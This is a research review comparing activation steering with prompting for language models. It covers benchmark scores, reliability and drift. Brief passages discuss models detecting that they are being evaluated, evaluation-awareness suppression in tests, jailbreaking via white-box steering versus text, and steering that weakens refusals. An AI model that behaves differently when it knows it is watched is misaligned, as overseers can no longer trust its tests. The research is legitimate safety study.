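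Turner and colleagues also concede that prompting is "more flexible and even cheaper", and that having to choose a layer and a strength makes steering harder to use. They doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill. Their case for it depends on the behaviours that prompts fail to produce, and on being able to strengthen or weaken a behaviour without rewriting the prompt.

### Prompting as the baseline to beat

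A method that needs white-box access should at least outperform one that needs only a text box. In *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues objected that existing tests of steering covered only a few methods at a very small scale. They wanted to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on long answers and a wide range of concepts. They called the results "sobering evidence" of steering's limits, but also wrote that steering "has not yet exhausted its potential".

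Wu draws a rule from this in *On representation steering*: "Always start with a simple (i.e., prompting) baseline." Prompting comes first because developers train language models heavily to follow instructions, and a prompt makes use of that training. Ordinary training does not prepare a model for a vector added to one of its middle layers. Steering also requires storing the vector and building it into the software that runs the model.

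Steering may also lose its advantage over prompting as models improve, because prompting becomes more effective. Alex Turner, first author of the 2023 paper on activation engineering, later worked with Mark Kurzeja to train steering vectors for Google's Gemini 1.5 models. The vectors made the models more truthful on a standard test. After an update to the models, prompting became much more effective, the vectors no longer beat it, and the project ended. Turner and Kurzeja remained interested in vectors that apply only under certain conditions, especially for preventing specific failures.

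Sean Goedecke, in the blog post *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* (2026), calls steering a "middle class" idea. The large AI companies don't need it because they can train a model to behave as they want. Ordinary users can't try it because they reach models through a text interface. The middle group is people who run open-weight models, which Goedecke until recently thought were too weak to be worth steering. He argues that even this group can often use a prompt instead, since prompts also change the activations and their wording gives extremely fine control. For example, there is little point in building a vector for longer answers if the user can ask for them.

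Goedecke then considers two things that might be hard to ask for in a prompt. One is intelligence, since telling a model that it is an expert used to improve its answers but no longer does. Goedecke doubts that a steering vector would work instead, because a concept that complex may involve nearly all of the model's weights. Replacing GPT-2's activations at every layer with those of a much stronger model of the same design would improve the answers, but they would come from the stronger model.

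The other possibility is a vector that replaces a very long prompt, for example by capturing everything a model learns from reading a company's code. This would save a lot of context, but Goedecke expects it would take a full fine-tune. These are intuitions about two ambitious goals, and they don't rule out a vector for something simpler that is still hard to put into words.

In May 2026, Goedecke allowed about six months for people to find practical uses for steering, because capable open models and tools with built-in steering were becoming available. One such tool, DwarfStar 4, runs the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a user's own computer. At the time, its steering did little more than change the length of answers, which a prompt can also do.

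Wu defends prompting as the default but thinks steering may be safer and more robust when an operator needs to suppress a behaviour dependably. Users can add text that contradicts, reinterprets or buries an instruction never to mention a subject, but they can't edit a vector that the operator's software adds. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu and colleagues call prompting "brittle" and present their trained vectors as an alternative for both adding and suppressing concepts. These positions are compatible as long as the vectors have to beat a good prompt before they replace it.

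### Two ways of changing the same thing

If prompts and vectors both change what a model computes, it may be more useful to ask how they relate than which is better. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain both in terms of the model's belief in a concept, such as that it should be answering formally. In Bayesian statistics, a belief depends on a prior (how likely something seemed beforehand) and on the evidence since then. Bigelow and colleagues argue that the examples in a prompt supply evidence, while a steering vector changes the prior.

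Suppose a company puts ten formal sample answers in its prompt. Each one gives the model more evidence that it should answer formally. A formality vector makes the model more likely to answer formally before it has read any examples, so a company that uses both should need fewer of them. A company without access to the activations could add more examples instead.

The same account may limit Wu's case for suppression. If a vector changes only the prior, enough contrary evidence should outweigh it. A user who keeps supplying examples of the forbidden behaviour might eventually overcome the vector, though it would take longer than without one. Bigelow and colleagues tested their theory mainly on either-or concepts, with one way of making vectors, so the theory may not hold for everything people want to steer.

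Heyman and Vandeputte are more interested in building better vectors, and ask, "Can we learn from prompt steering to create better activation steering methods?" Researchers can calculate a prompt's exact effect on the activations by running the model on the same answer with and without the instruction, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. A steering method can learn to reproduce this difference. If it learns only from cases where the prompt worked, it might outperform the prompt.

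An operator who has a good prompt could just use it. Imitating that prompt with steering requires white-box access and extra training, whereas anyone can use the prompt itself. The imitation is worth making only if it does something the prompt doesn't, such as working more often or letting the operator adjust its strength. Heyman and Vandeputte also use steering and prompting together, which suits an operator who already has access and doesn't have to choose between them.

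### An instrument for studying and testing models

Steering has uses besides serving customers. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers traditionally changed activations to learn what those activations do. In a recent example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 while suppressing its awareness of being evaluated. Goedecke's impression is that Anthropic studies steering mostly for interpretability and safety, and trains its models when it wants them to behave differently.

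If steering is mainly an instrument, people need to know how to interpret its results. Mishra and colleagues compare it to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by external stimulation. The movement shows that the muscle can move that way, but not that anyone could persuade the person to move it. They conclude from their proof about steered activations that, similarly, "controllability does not imply prompt-reachability".

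Mishra and colleagues therefore want safety tests to report how often people can make a model misbehave through text separately from how easily someone with white-box access can do so. A single score for how easily a model can be "jailbroken" (made to ignore its safety training) hides the difference. A company that offers only a text interface would care most about the text result. Both results matter for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can steer it, and they accept that this is a real danger. They also point out that some text attacks may succeed without resembling steering, so resistance to steering wouldn't make a model safe from text attacks.

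Their argument also matters for research. A vector may push a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it usually works. This is a good reason to check conclusions from steering against unsteered behaviour. Mishra and colleagues still call steering a powerful form of control, and think it can reach activations that prompts can't. Turner and colleagues hoped it could and see this as an advantage of steering, while Mishra and colleagues see it as a reason not to generalise from steering to prompts.

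Mishra and colleagues also reject the idea that prompting and steering are equivalent. They find the theory of Bigelow and colleagues a "useful abstraction", but object that no set of examples is guaranteed to produce the same activations as a vector. Both sides could be right, because Bigelow and colleagues predict how likely a model is to give a certain answer, and two different sets of activations can lead to the same answer. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to know how the model produces formal replies, but not to an operator who only wants the replies.

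### Four questions that divide the views

The disagreements come down to how strong an effect each method has, how consistent it is, how finely it can be controlled, and whether the same effect is possible with less access. Each view needs different answers:

| Question | Steering is a separate form of control | Prompting is the baseline to beat | Both change the same thing | Steering is a research instrument |
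|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which has the stronger effect? | Steering, at least where prompts fail | Prompting, for most behaviours | Using both, or learning from prompts, improves on ordinary steering | Steering only has to be strong enough for an experiment |
| Which is more consistent? | Steering, across inputs, wordings and long conversations | Prompting is consistent enough, except perhaps for suppression | Both vary in ways that one theory can predict | A vector has to work reliably in the tests that use it |
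| Which gives finer control? | Steering, with a smooth change in strength and few side effects | Prompting, through the choice of words | The effects of examples and vectors combine predictably | A vector has to change little besides the property under study |
| Can less access achieve the same effect? | No, for some useful behaviours | Yes, for most purposes | Often, because text can move behaviour in the same direction | Not for the activations, and text may or may not produce the same behaviour |

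An average over hundreds of concepts is good evidence about which method to try first, but it can't refute Turner and colleagues' view, which requires only that steering produce some valuable behaviours that prompts don't. A few such behaviours wouldn't make steering a sensible default, though. Where the two methods do equally well, prompting is the better choice because it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

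The advantage steering needs over prompting depends on who is choosing. A company that already runs an open-weight model would mainly have to pay for some engineering, so a modest improvement could be enough. A customer of a closed model would need a much better reason, because they would have to switch to another model, which may be less capable. An auditor may need steering even if prompting controls the model better, because a prompt can't always prevent the model from detecting that it is being tested.

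## Does steering or prompting change behaviour more strongly?

Much of the evidence that prompting is stronger than steering comes from *AXBENCH*, a 2025 test by Wu and colleagues. It covers two small open models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Other researchers have since used it to test better steering methods, and in May 2026 one of them scored higher than prompting.

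### What the AXBENCH score rewards

*AXBENCH* has four subsets, two for each model, and each subset pairs one layer with 500 concepts. A concept might be the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, the model answers ten instructions drawn at random from a public collection of everyday requests. Most of them have nothing to do with the concept, so a good answer has to carry out the instruction and also bring the concept in. A judge, GPT-4o mini, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

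$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three is 0, so is the overall score.

Suppose the instruction asks for a pasta recipe. If steering has no effect, the model writes a normal recipe that doesn't mention the bridge, which scores 0, 2 and 2. If steering is far too strong, the model may write "bridge bridge bridge", which scores 2, 0 and 0. An ordinary average would give the second answer 0.67 and the first 1.33, a good mark even though steering did nothing. The harmonic mean is 0 for both. A slightly clumsy recipe that mentions the bridge scores 2, 2 and 1, and its harmonic mean is 1.5. The score therefore measures how strong an effect a method can have while the answer stays usable.

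For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction for each concept and put it before the user's request. At layer 20, the average scores were:

| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
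| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE features | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting scored about four times as high as the difference of means on the smaller model and more than three times as high on the larger one. Even ReFT-r1, which learns its direction by gradient descent, scored below prompting, and the gap was wider on the larger model. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 did better at layer 10 than at layer 20, scoring 0.633 against 0.698 for prompting, so the choice of layer explains part of the gap at layer 20.

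### Better vectors narrow the gap

RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of responses with and without the concept, raised the layer-20 scores to 0.606 and 0.892, or 83% of prompting's score on both models. Wu and colleagues also tested RePS on Gemma 3, with 100 concepts and longer answers. The vector scored 1.230 against prompting's 1.486 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 1.269 against 1.547 on the 27-billion one, which is again 82–83%. The ratio is this steady partly by chance, because it depends on the layer. At layer 10 of the smallest model, RePS beat prompting by 0.756 to 0.698, but at layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.624 against 1.072. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a single vector gets closer to prompting's score as models grow.

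When no user tried to override the instruction, prompting was also better than RePS at keeping a concept out of an answer. Prompting scored 1.258 and RePS 1.031 on the 27-billion-parameter model, and the gap was similar or larger on the other models.

A more elaborate steering method roughly matched prompting, but only on concepts from its training. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second language model on about 16,000 concepts to produce steering vectors. This model uses a description of the concept and the steered model's activations on the user's request to produce a vector for that request. On new requests involving the training concepts, it scored 0.742 and 1.091 on the two Gemma 2 models, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On concepts outside its training, it scored 0.608 and 0.934, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting.

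HyperSteer's scores on familiar concepts fell to 0.512 and 0.751 when Sun and colleagues hid the user's request from the second model, so that it produced one vector per concept. Much of HyperSteer's strength therefore comes from fitting the vector to the request, which a prompt does automatically. To match a sentence of instructions, HyperSteer used white-box access, a second model and thousands of training concepts.

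### Prompting as uneven steering

Heyman and Vandeputte, who treat prompting as a form of steering, use this view to explain why ordinary steering is weaker. They write the activation at token $i$ of a prompted answer as

$$h_i^{\text{prompted}} = h_i + \Delta_i$$

where $h_i$ is the activation at the same token when the model reads the same answer without the instruction. The difference $\Delta_i$ is the push that the prompt gives at that token.

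Ordinary steering could reproduce these pushes exactly only if they all lay along one direction, so that $\Delta_i = c_i v$, and the strength $c_i$ were the same at every token. The first condition is plausible for a simple trait if the linear representation hypothesis is roughly right, but the strength varies from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the pushes from a prompt that asks for sycophancy in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and found large ones at some tokens and almost none at others. Other traits and models gave similar results. The pushes were largest at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the answer could go either way, such as after an opening "I" that could be followed by "agree" or "doubt".

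Suppose a prompt pushes five successive tokens by 0, 0, 9, 0 and 1. A constant vector with the same total pushes each token by 2, which is too weak at the third token, where the direction of the answer is decided, and disturbs three tokens that the prompt leaves alone. Increasing the strength to 9 would fix the third token but disturb the others much more. This may be why a steered model often loses fluency before its behaviour changes as much as it would with a good prompt.

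### Learning the strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte's own method, Prompt Steering Replacement or PSR, keeps a single direction but calculates a strength for each token from the activation itself:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\, \lambda_i\, v, \qquad \lambda_i = \max(0,\; h_i \cdot w + b)$$

The list $w$ and the number $b$ determine where the method pushes, and $v$ determines the direction. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2$, a token with activation (5, 1) gets a strength of 3, and one with activation (1, 4) gets a strength of 0. The operator can still scale the whole effect with $\alpha$.

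To train the method, Heyman and Vandeputte first have the model answer questions with the instruction in its prompt, and use judges to discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the trait. They then run the model on the remaining answers without the instruction, and adjust $v$, $w$ and $b$ to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. They compare activations at the steered layer and all later layers. They also tried the more usual objective, which rewards a high probability for the wanted answer without comparing activations.

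They applied both objectives at one layer or at every layer, with constant or varying strength. The *AXBENCH* scores, for comparison with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting, were:

| Model and objective | One layer, constant | One layer, varying | All layers, constant | All layers, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, answer probability | 0.504 | 0.618 | 0.792 | 0.690 |
| 2 billion, imitation | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.783 | 0.871 |
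| 9 billion, answer probability | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.757 | 0.827 |
| 9 billion, imitation | 0.903 | 0.900 | 1.053 | 1.120 |

The best version beat prompting on both models, but varying the steering strength explains only part of its success. On the larger model, a constant vector at one layer scored 0.633 when trained on the usual objective and 0.903 when trained to imitate what a successful prompt does inside the model. Steering at all layers raised the score to 1.053, and varying the strength added another 0.067. When the imitation-trained vector acted at only one layer, varying its strength made no difference on that model. The ordinary vector therefore has at least three limitations: it acts at one layer, its strength is constant, and it isn't trained to imitate a prompt's internal effects.

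Pushing every token equally also does less harm than the five-token example suggests, because later layers partly correct the error. In Llama 3.2, adding a constant vector at one layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. But a few layers later, the activations were closer to the prompted ones than they were without steering. The model had apparently shifted some of the push to the tokens where it was needed.

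PSR's stronger effect came with answers that were less relevant to the instruction. On the smaller model, the best version of PSR raised the concept score from prompting's 0.719 to 1.064, but relevance fell from 1.760 to 1.427. On the larger model, the concept score rose from 1.055 to 1.202 and relevance fell from 1.858 to 1.743. The harmonic mean still rose because the concept score was prompting's lowest. A user who mainly wanted an answer to the question might prefer the prompt.

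### Personas at equal coherence

A comparison of strength is hard to interpret if one method produces worse text. For three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate), Heyman and Vandeputte therefore searched for the steering strength at which steered answers were on average as coherent as prompted ones, then compared how strongly each method brought out the trait. Scores run from 0 to 100:

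| Method | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The difference-of-means vector scored far lower at this level of coherence. When Heyman and Vandeputte let coherence fall to 80 out of 100, its scores rose to 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8. Someone who looked only at the trait scores for Qwen might conclude that this vector was slightly stronger than a prompt.

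PSR at all layers matched or beat prompting on all three models. On the two Llama models, prompting already scored near the maximum. Qwen was the only model on which prompting often fell short, and PSR scored 12 points higher there. A constant vector trained by imitation and applied at all layers scored almost as high on Qwen, at 83.6.

### Following exact instructions

IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a script can check, such as writing in lower case, avoiding commas or answering in JSON. No judge model has to decide whether an answer succeeds. Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 types of formatting instruction from an extended version of this test. Here imitation worked less well, probably because the changes these instructions cause don't lie along one direction, so the usual objective gave better results. The table shows the percentage of instructions the models followed,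 with coherence in brackets:

| Model | Prompting | PSR, one layer | PSR, all layers | Prompting with PSR at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 (84.6) | 62.8 (89.1) | 69.0 (85.4) | 89.8 (82.2) |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 66.8 (88.6) | 54.9 (89.5) | 68.7 (90.6) | 83.2 (84.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 (81.5) | 62.7 (87.6) | 61.1 (84.1) | 85.5 (75.5) |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 85.7 (94.8) | 66.1 (95.5) | 71.9 (82.3) | 93.1 (94.6) |

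Prompting had its clearest lead on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the largest of the four models and the best at following instructions. On the other three, the better version of PSR scored within a few points of prompting or slightly above it.

Some of these instructions contain a number, such as "3 sections", and one vector for "sections" cannot specify how many. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five instruction types that need such details, PSR at all layers beat prompting on every model except the larger Gemma, where prompting still led by 85.4% to 78.1%. The omitted types do show a weakness of steering, because changing "3" to "4" in a prompt is easy, while a steering vector would need some separate way to represent the number.

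Using both methods together gave much better results than using either alone, though the gain depended on the version of PSR. Adding PSR at one layer to the prompt raised the success rate by 7 to 24 points. Coherence fell by 6 points on Mistral, 4 on the smaller Gemma and 2 on Phi-3-mini, and hardly changed on the larger Gemma. On the larger Gemma, adding PSR at all layers to the prompt raised the success rate by only 2 points, to 87.6%, and cut coherence from 94.8 to 80.0. An operator who already has white-box access and needs a model to follow a format reliably has good reason to try a prompt with light steering at one layer.

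### Does AXBENCH favour prompting?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE feature descriptions behind the *AXBENCH* concepts often concern particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Xu and colleagues, who built a rival test with several levels of detail, object that the instructions in *AXBENCH* are a random sample and not designed to test each concept. The bigger problem for a comparison with prompting is that every concept starts out as a written description, which a prompt can repeat. The test therefore contains few of the behaviours Turner and colleagues had in mind, which people don't know how to ask for.

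On other tasks, steering can come out ahead. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from the average activation for a concept, subtract the average over all concepts, and filter out directions in which the other concepts vary as much as the target does. This needs no gradient descent. Their results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters were:

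| Task | No control | Prompting | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AXBENCH* concepts (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Truthful and informative answers (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
| Emotions (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 89.4 |

In both Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-8B, the filtered vector also beat prompting on the last three tasks but lost to it on *AXBENCH* concepts. This suggests that prompting's lead is largest for topics, which are easy to name, and smaller or absent for traits and moods.

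But the prompts in this comparison were weak. They were short instructions such as "Focus on incorporating [the concept] throughout your responses", and Gemma's answers were worse with the truthfulness prompt than with no prompt. Meanwhile, Xenos and colleagues tuned the filtered vector separately for each concept.

The effect of prompting depends on how the prompt is worded. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed one-sentence instruction with instructions that a language model wrote for each concept. On 50 concepts in the smaller Gemma 2, the fixed sentence raised the concept score by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30, while the tailored instructions raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by only 0.11. A steering method that outperforms a one-line prompt may therefore still do worse than a more carefully written one.

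*AXBENCH* gave steering an advantage over even the tailored prompts. It used the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, but only one prompt, with no similar search for the best wording. Steering still lost in 2025, which makes that result more convincing. The same advantage makes PSR's later win less convincing, because the margin was only 0.045 on the larger model, and choosing the best of several prompts might have erased it.

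Differences in training can matter more than the choice between steering and prompting. In *AXBENCH*, a vector trained only to make the wanted responses likely scored 0.001 and 0.024 at layer 20, close to complete failure. The RePS paper reports 0.568 and 0.788 for nearly the same objective, with a wider search over training settings and randomly varied steering strength during training. Heyman and Vandeputte's version scored 0.504 and 0.633. A low score for a steering method may therefore reflect how one team implemented it.

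### Can the judges be trusted?

Most of these scores come from language models. Yang and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues checked the *AXBENCH* judge by having five people each rate 30 answers. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's, compared with 0.57 among the people themselves. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, though both correlations were only moderate. Averaging over 500 concepts largely removes random disagreement, but it would not remove a systematic preference for one style of answer.

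Xenos and colleagues ran a larger check of the judge, with 23 people and 296 answers. The people ranked four steering methods and the unsteered model in the same order as the judge. They were more lenient than the judge about fluency, which could matter when comparing a fluent prompted answer with a slightly awkward steered one. The study included no prompted answers, so it supports the judge's rankings of steering methods but provides little evidence about its comparisons of steering with prompting. The IFEval success rates don't depend on a judge, although the coherence scores still do.

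### The price of a stronger effect

*AXBENCH* also doesn't measure damage that doesn't appear in a short answer to an everyday request. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models and measured eleven side effects, including changes in general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusal of harmful requests. They confirmed that PSR at all layers induces concepts more strongly than prompting does. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range.

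No steering method in the study had both a stronger effect than prompting and fewer side effects on average. This result doesn't depend much on how the eleven measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings for each model, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both strength and side effects. That share fell to about 90% when nearly all the weight went to a few measures.

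An operator who needs more of a concept than the prompt delivers can still get it from PSR, if the losses elsewhere are acceptable. Steering beats prompting on the intensity of the effect, but on these two models it did not achieve greater intensity without extra damage. Methods that build a vector from averages, without training, generally had the worst balance between intensity and damage.

### An experiment that would settle the question

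The models in these comparisons have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the tests of HyperSteer and PSR stop at 9 billion. Prompting improves as models get better at following instructions. Its *AXBENCH* score rose from 0.731 to 1.075 between the two Gemma 2 models and was about 1.5 out of 2 on Gemma 3, though that test used different concepts and longer answers. If a current large model scores close to 2 with prompting, steering can't score much higher on this kind of concept. Steering could still be stronger than prompting for behaviour that developers have trained the model to avoid, or that nobody can describe well.

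A decisive test would use the best current open-weight models, and ideally a developer would repeat it on a closed model. The researchers would choose the behaviours in advance, including some that are easy to describe, some that are easier to show in examples than to describe, and some that training has suppressed. They would tune each method with the same number of attempts on requests kept separate from the test, so that the search over prompts is as long as the search over steering layers and strengths. The steering methods should include PSR at all layers and a vector for each request, as in HyperSteer, because showing that prompting beats difference-of-means vectors would no longer prove much. The test should also include prompting and steering combined.

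The researchers would then compare how strongly each method changes behaviour when both have the same level of side effects. Scripts would score the answers where possible, and people who don't know which method produced each answer would score the rest. The researchers should report each behaviour separately, because an average could hide a few that only steering produced.

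## Is steering more consistent than prompting?

Average scores are little help in judging how often a method fails, or whether a small change in the conversation would stop it working. Steering can have different effects even though the software adds the same vector every time, because the later layers respond to the vector together with everything else in the activation.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

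Rimsky and colleagues reported how far Contrastive Activation Addition moved the average answer. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues looked at each question separately. They built vectors for 40 behaviours and tested them on Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 Chat (14 billion).

Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Let $m(\alpha)$ be the score the model gives to that answer's letter at steering strength $\alpha$, minus the score it gives to the other letter. The researchers measured $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Because the strengths balance around zero, the slope of the line is

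$$s = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\, m(\alpha_i)}{\sum_i \alpha_i^2}$$

Suppose $m$ is measured only at strengths −1, 0 and 1. A question where $m$ is −1, 0.5 and 2 at these strengths has a slope of 3/2 = 1.5, so steering works as intended. A question where $m$ is 1, 0.5 and 0 has a slope of −0.5, so steering towards the behaviour makes the model less likely to choose it. The average slope is 0.5, and someone who saw only the average would conclude that the vector works.

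For every behaviour, some questions had negative slopes, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way. The corrigibility vector did well, and most of its questions had slopes close to a high median. For several other behaviours, almost half of the questions moved the wrong way. A useless vector would produce roughly the same result, because chance alone would push about half of the questions in each direction.

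Part of the variation came from the answer format. Like Rimsky and colleagues, Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour. The vectors still worked better when the answer showing the behaviour had a particular letter, which differed between behaviours, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". These biases explained much of the variation between questions for some behaviours but little for others.

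Robertson and colleagues blame some poor steering results on using one fixed layer. Tan and colleagues did fix the layer for each model, but when they searched all the layers again for the behaviours with the worst results, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already chosen.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean an identical order). Correlations were also high when the researchers added Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion). The failures therefore seem to depend mainly on the behaviour and the examples that represent it, and they aren't limited to one small model.

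### What unreliable vectors have in common

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this unreliability in the model's activations. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a fuller account. The researchers tested 36 of the same behaviours on Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters), using 250 contrast pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. At strength 1, steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

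Vectors worked better when the contrast pairs agreed on a direction. One way to see this agreement is to compare the average length of the differences with the length of their average:

$$M = \frac{\text{average of } \|h_i^+ - h_i^-\|}{\|v\|}$$

If all the differences point in the same direction, $M$ is 1. For the differences (2, 0) and (4, −2), the average is (3, −1) and $M$ is 1.02. For (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the first components cancel, so the average is only (0, 1) and $M$ is 3.2. In Braun's data, $M$ was around 2 for the behaviours easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest.

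Differences in vector length complicate this comparison. Braun steered every behaviour at strength 1, and a vector shortened by cancellation changes the activations less at that strength. The shorter length could explain some of the weak effects, but not why answers to many questions shifted in the opposite direction.

The other predictor is how well the activations with and without the behaviour separate along the vector. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the two groups along that line, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations, the separation is

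$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

If two groups average 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give $d' = 4$ and the groups barely overlap, while standard deviations of 2 give $d' = 1$ and they overlap heavily. Effects were larger, and fewer questions moved the wrong way, when separation or agreement was greater.

Even for the behaviours that steering controlled poorly, a trained classifier could find another direction that almost completely separated activations with the behaviour from those without it. But no single shift along the difference of means could reliably turn one group into the other. A trained vector might do better, although directions that separate examples well often steer poorly. Braun expects trained vectors such as BiPO's to show the same pattern, but did not test them.

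These are correlations from one old model on multiple-choice questions. They are still useful because an operator can calculate both measures from the contrast pairs before steering and discard a vector that looks unreliable. Someone with only black-box access has to try a prompt on many inputs to learn how reliable it is.

Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun and colleagues report how often a written instruction moves an answer the wrong way. Prompts fail on some inputs, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting tests, but ignoring an instruction is different from doing the opposite. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to run both on the same questions, adjust the steering strength until the average effects match, and count the questions that each method moves the wrong way. They should include open-ended questions, where a bias towards one answer letter can't affect the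 result.

### Changes of wording

The operator's choice of words affects both methods, whether they are writing an instruction for a prompt or choosing example texts for a vector. Yang and colleagues found that instructions tailored to each concept worked better than their fixed sentence.

Braun's thesis compares seven ways of writing the texts used to make a steering vector, which differ in whether they include instructions, worked examples and a completed answer. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost at right angles. On average they worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one was usually hard to steer with the others. But two vectors with similar average effects on the same behaviour could help on different questions, and for some pairs the effects were negatively correlated across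 questions.

Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that the source text made a large difference to success. They scored free text and searched for the best layer and strength, while Braun measured answer letters at one layer and one strength. Braun's test questions also had the same format as one of the seven training texts, which may have favoured that version. Ye and colleagues' result is more relevant to an operator who wants open-ended answers.

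Even with a fixed prompt or vector, users will phrase their questions differently. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested how this variation affects function vectors, which represent a task such as "give the opposite". To build one, Nadaf subtracted the activations for prompts with incorrect worked examples from those for prompts with correct ones. Adding the result to the model's activations should make it perform the task without any examples.

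The study covered 12 tasks with eight templates each. For opposites, one template was "The opposite of X is" and another was "antonym(X) =". Nadaf built a vector from each template and tried it on the other seven, which gave 4,032 combinations across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy for seven of the tasks on the base version of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters):

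| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Opposite | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capital of a country | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Capitalise a word | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 31.6% |

Across the nine tasks where steering worked at all on this model, changing the template lowered performance by about 4 percentage points on average. Vectors transferred no worse between styles, such as from a sentence to something resembling computer code, than between two templates of the same style. Most poor transfers involved vectors that had also worked badly on their own template. Nadaf found that once the task was known, the similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted transfer, which fits Braun's finding that quite different vectors can have similar average effects.

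This is encouraging for steering, but only to a degree. Nadaf reports results at the best layer and strength, but an operator would have to choose both in advance. The answers were only a few tokens long, and none of the templates was designed to defeat the vector. Finding the plural of a word is also a more definite task than staying formal for several paragraphs.

Nadaf cites work by Sclar and colleagues on how sensitive prompting is to formatting, but doesn't test whether function vectors are less sensitive. One could test this by writing, for example, 20 versions of an instruction, using each as a prompt, and building a vector from the activations each produces. If the vectors' success rates varied less than the prompts' on the same questions, steering would be more consistent in this respect. Equal variation would mean that the vectors had inherited the prompts' sensitivity.

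### Why a system prompt may fade

Steering should have its clearest advantage over prompting in long conversations, because the software can keep adding the vector, while the model has to divide its attention between the system prompt and a growing amount of other text.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how long a prompt's influence lasts. The researchers had two copies of a model talk to each other under different system prompts. One might have to answer in French while the other had to be joyful. At each round, the researchers went back and replaced the message to the first copy with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a script checked whether the answer was in French. They wrote 100 system prompts and ran 200 conversations.

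Both LLaMA 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, and the LLaMA model began to adopt the other copy's instruction. Both models are old, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer work by Robinette and colleagues, who found that compliance fell as conversations got longer in several model architectures.

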